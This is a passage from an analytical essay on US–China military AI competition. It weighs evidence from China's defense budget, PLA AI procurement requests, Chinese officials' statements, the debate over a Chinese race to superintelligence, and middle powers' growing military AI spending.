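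This is good evidence that American rhetoric has not caused a surge in China's official budget. It does little to show that Beijing responds to weapons rather than rhetoric, because American military spending and trade policy also changed a lot over these years without visibly affecting the budget.

Steady growth in military spending can also hide a change in priorities. China's announced military budget kept growing steadily as its economy slowed, so it rose from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2021 to about 1.4 percent in 2026. Beijing chose to protect military spending during the slowdown, and American pressure may have been one of its reasons.

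China can also move money within its military budget. Equipment's share of the official budget rose from about 33 percent in 2010 to 41 percent in 2017, the last year for which China published the figure. One percent of the 2026 budget is about $2.8 billion, slightly more than CSET's highest estimate of the PLA's total AI spending in 2018. The PLA could therefore have doubled its AI spending since then without any visible effect on the total budget.

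A long-term schedule may explain the steadiness. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that Xi wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and become a world-class military by mid-century. A military that follows such a schedule has little reason to change its budget in response to individual speeches in Washington. But the schedule has changed. Earlier leaders had planned to finish modernizing around mid-century, and Xi moved the date forward to 2035 at the same 2017 congress where he called for military AI. American plans may have influenced that decision, but no public record gives the reasons for it.

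### What the PLA tries to buy

Purchase requests are better evidence of purpose than budgets are because they describe what the military wants a product to do. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and closely read those about command, sensing, communications and targeting.

Researchers found that China's requests emphasized countering American advantages. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, and others were for ways to counter American satellites. The United States has had carriers, submarines and satellites for decades, so the requests look like responses to American forces that China might have to fight, not to recent speeches about a race.

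The researchers did not count how many requests served each purpose, because many were vague or had several purposes, so their description of what the requests emphasized is a judgment. They also saw no classified documents. Some requests, such as those for tools to monitor people's phones, had nothing to do with the United States.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests quick experiments. A yearly budget doesn't show this kind of acceleration. However, many requests excluded companies less than three years old, which a military in a great hurry would be unlikely to do.

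One group of requests suggests that rivals' statements could matter more in the future. The PLA wants software that collects news and social media from around the world, follows political tensions and predicts events. An automated system could count every American threat, including those an experienced diplomat would ignore. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it signals to a military that uses such tools.

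Chinese military writers treat the United States as both an enemy and a model. Kania reports that China's Military Museum has a display of a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, but she finds that China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes drew on a close study of American defense innovation. The PLA has also requested American-designed chips from Nvidia and AMD.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published for a Chinese audience from 2020 to 2022. These writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, and many worried that the PLA was still behind. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who led the PLA's science and technology commission, likewise called AI a "rare strategic opportunity" to leap ahead.

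Admiration, like fear, can speed up a competition. If the PLA copies American programs because it thinks the American military knows best, it will react to what the Pentagon does even when it does not feel threatened. Softer rhetoric from Washington would then make little difference.

China also gives American officials material for new warnings. It highlighted unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A display can make a military look stronger than it is, as the Soviet air show of 1955 did, and outsiders can't tell from a parade how well a drone's software works.

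### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a longer passage, which includes his main argument: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

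He disputes the claim that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, though he does not deny that China competes in AI. Several facts support him. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the initiative is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Scharre does.

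The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is stronger evidence than the wording of a strategy, because a state could more easily leave a secret goal out of its public documents than hide the takeover of its largest data centers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on his work. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

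There is also evidence against him. In its latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, and contrasts Zhipu's roughly $2 billion in funding with the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is one start-up, and Alibaba alone plans to invest far more. Rhodium's comparison of the two countries' whole AI build-outs is fairer and still shows a large gap.

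*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States because of security concerns. It also cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI. That money is meant to finance a whole industry over several years, so it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

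China may also be showing restraint because it lacks the resources to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If a lack of resources is the main reason, the government might join a race to superintelligence once it had enough chips, but if it sees AI mainly as an economic tool, more chips would not change its goal. The present evidence fits both explanations.

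Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that no Chinese state program comparable to the Manhattan Project was visible by 2026, but there is still evidence of a wider competition. China says it aims to lead in AI, and its military wants to surpass the American one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", which include making AI cheaper and more widely used.

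### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of an arms race and blame the United States for encouraging one. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of having "significantly increased its defense expenditure" and undermined strategic stability. It also said that China had spent less than a quarter as much on defense as the United States in 2017, which was roughly accurate at market exchange rates.

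Chinese officials, like the American senators, compare military spending with the size of the economy when they want it to look modest. In March 2025, a spokesman for the country's legislature said China's military spending had been below 1.5 percent of GDP for many years.

In 2021, China submitted a position paper to the United Nations that urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Such statements are easy to make and hard to reconcile with the PLA's own writings about leaping ahead, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wants to be seen than of what it plans to do.

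The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Three days after its release, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global organization for AI cooperation and did not announce a matching race.

The plan may have had a less visible effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at meetings in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is testimony that American words affected a Chinese debate, and it fits the concern in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries will drop safeguards because of each other. But it is one person's opinion at second hand,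 and no one has shown that China weakened a rule as a result.

### Middle powers

Military AI spending is also growing in countries that have little chance of winning a race against the United States or China. In a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes a boom in AI with military uses. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine are all developing military AI industries. By some estimates, defense start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for all of 2024.

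The $7.7 billion is a poor measure of what middle powers are doing because it includes American companies. One of them, the weapons maker Anduril, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, which would be about a third of the total. Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, raised €600 million the same month.

Bego calls Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 "a major factor" in the new interest but does not estimate its share. The war raised military budgets and showed that cheap drones and commercial satellite internet work in battle. Regional differences in spending growth support this explanation. According to SIPRI, military spending in 2024 grew by 17 percent in Europe, including Russia, and by about 6 percent in Asia and Oceania. If the contest between the United States and China were the main cause, one would expect faster growth in Asia. Japan comes closer to that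 pattern, since its spending rose by 21 percent and its government openly worries about China.

These figures cover all military spending, so they can't show how much of the growth in AI spending is due to Russia. Russia is probably the largest reason spending has grown in Europe, since governments there were slow to rearm while Americans were already warning about China's AI plans.

Bego's other main explanation is that many governments fear having armies or economies that rely on AI a foreign government could cut off. American talk of an AI race may add to this fear. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That gives countries with neither stack a reason to build their own. Europeans got a stronger reason in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for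 about a week.
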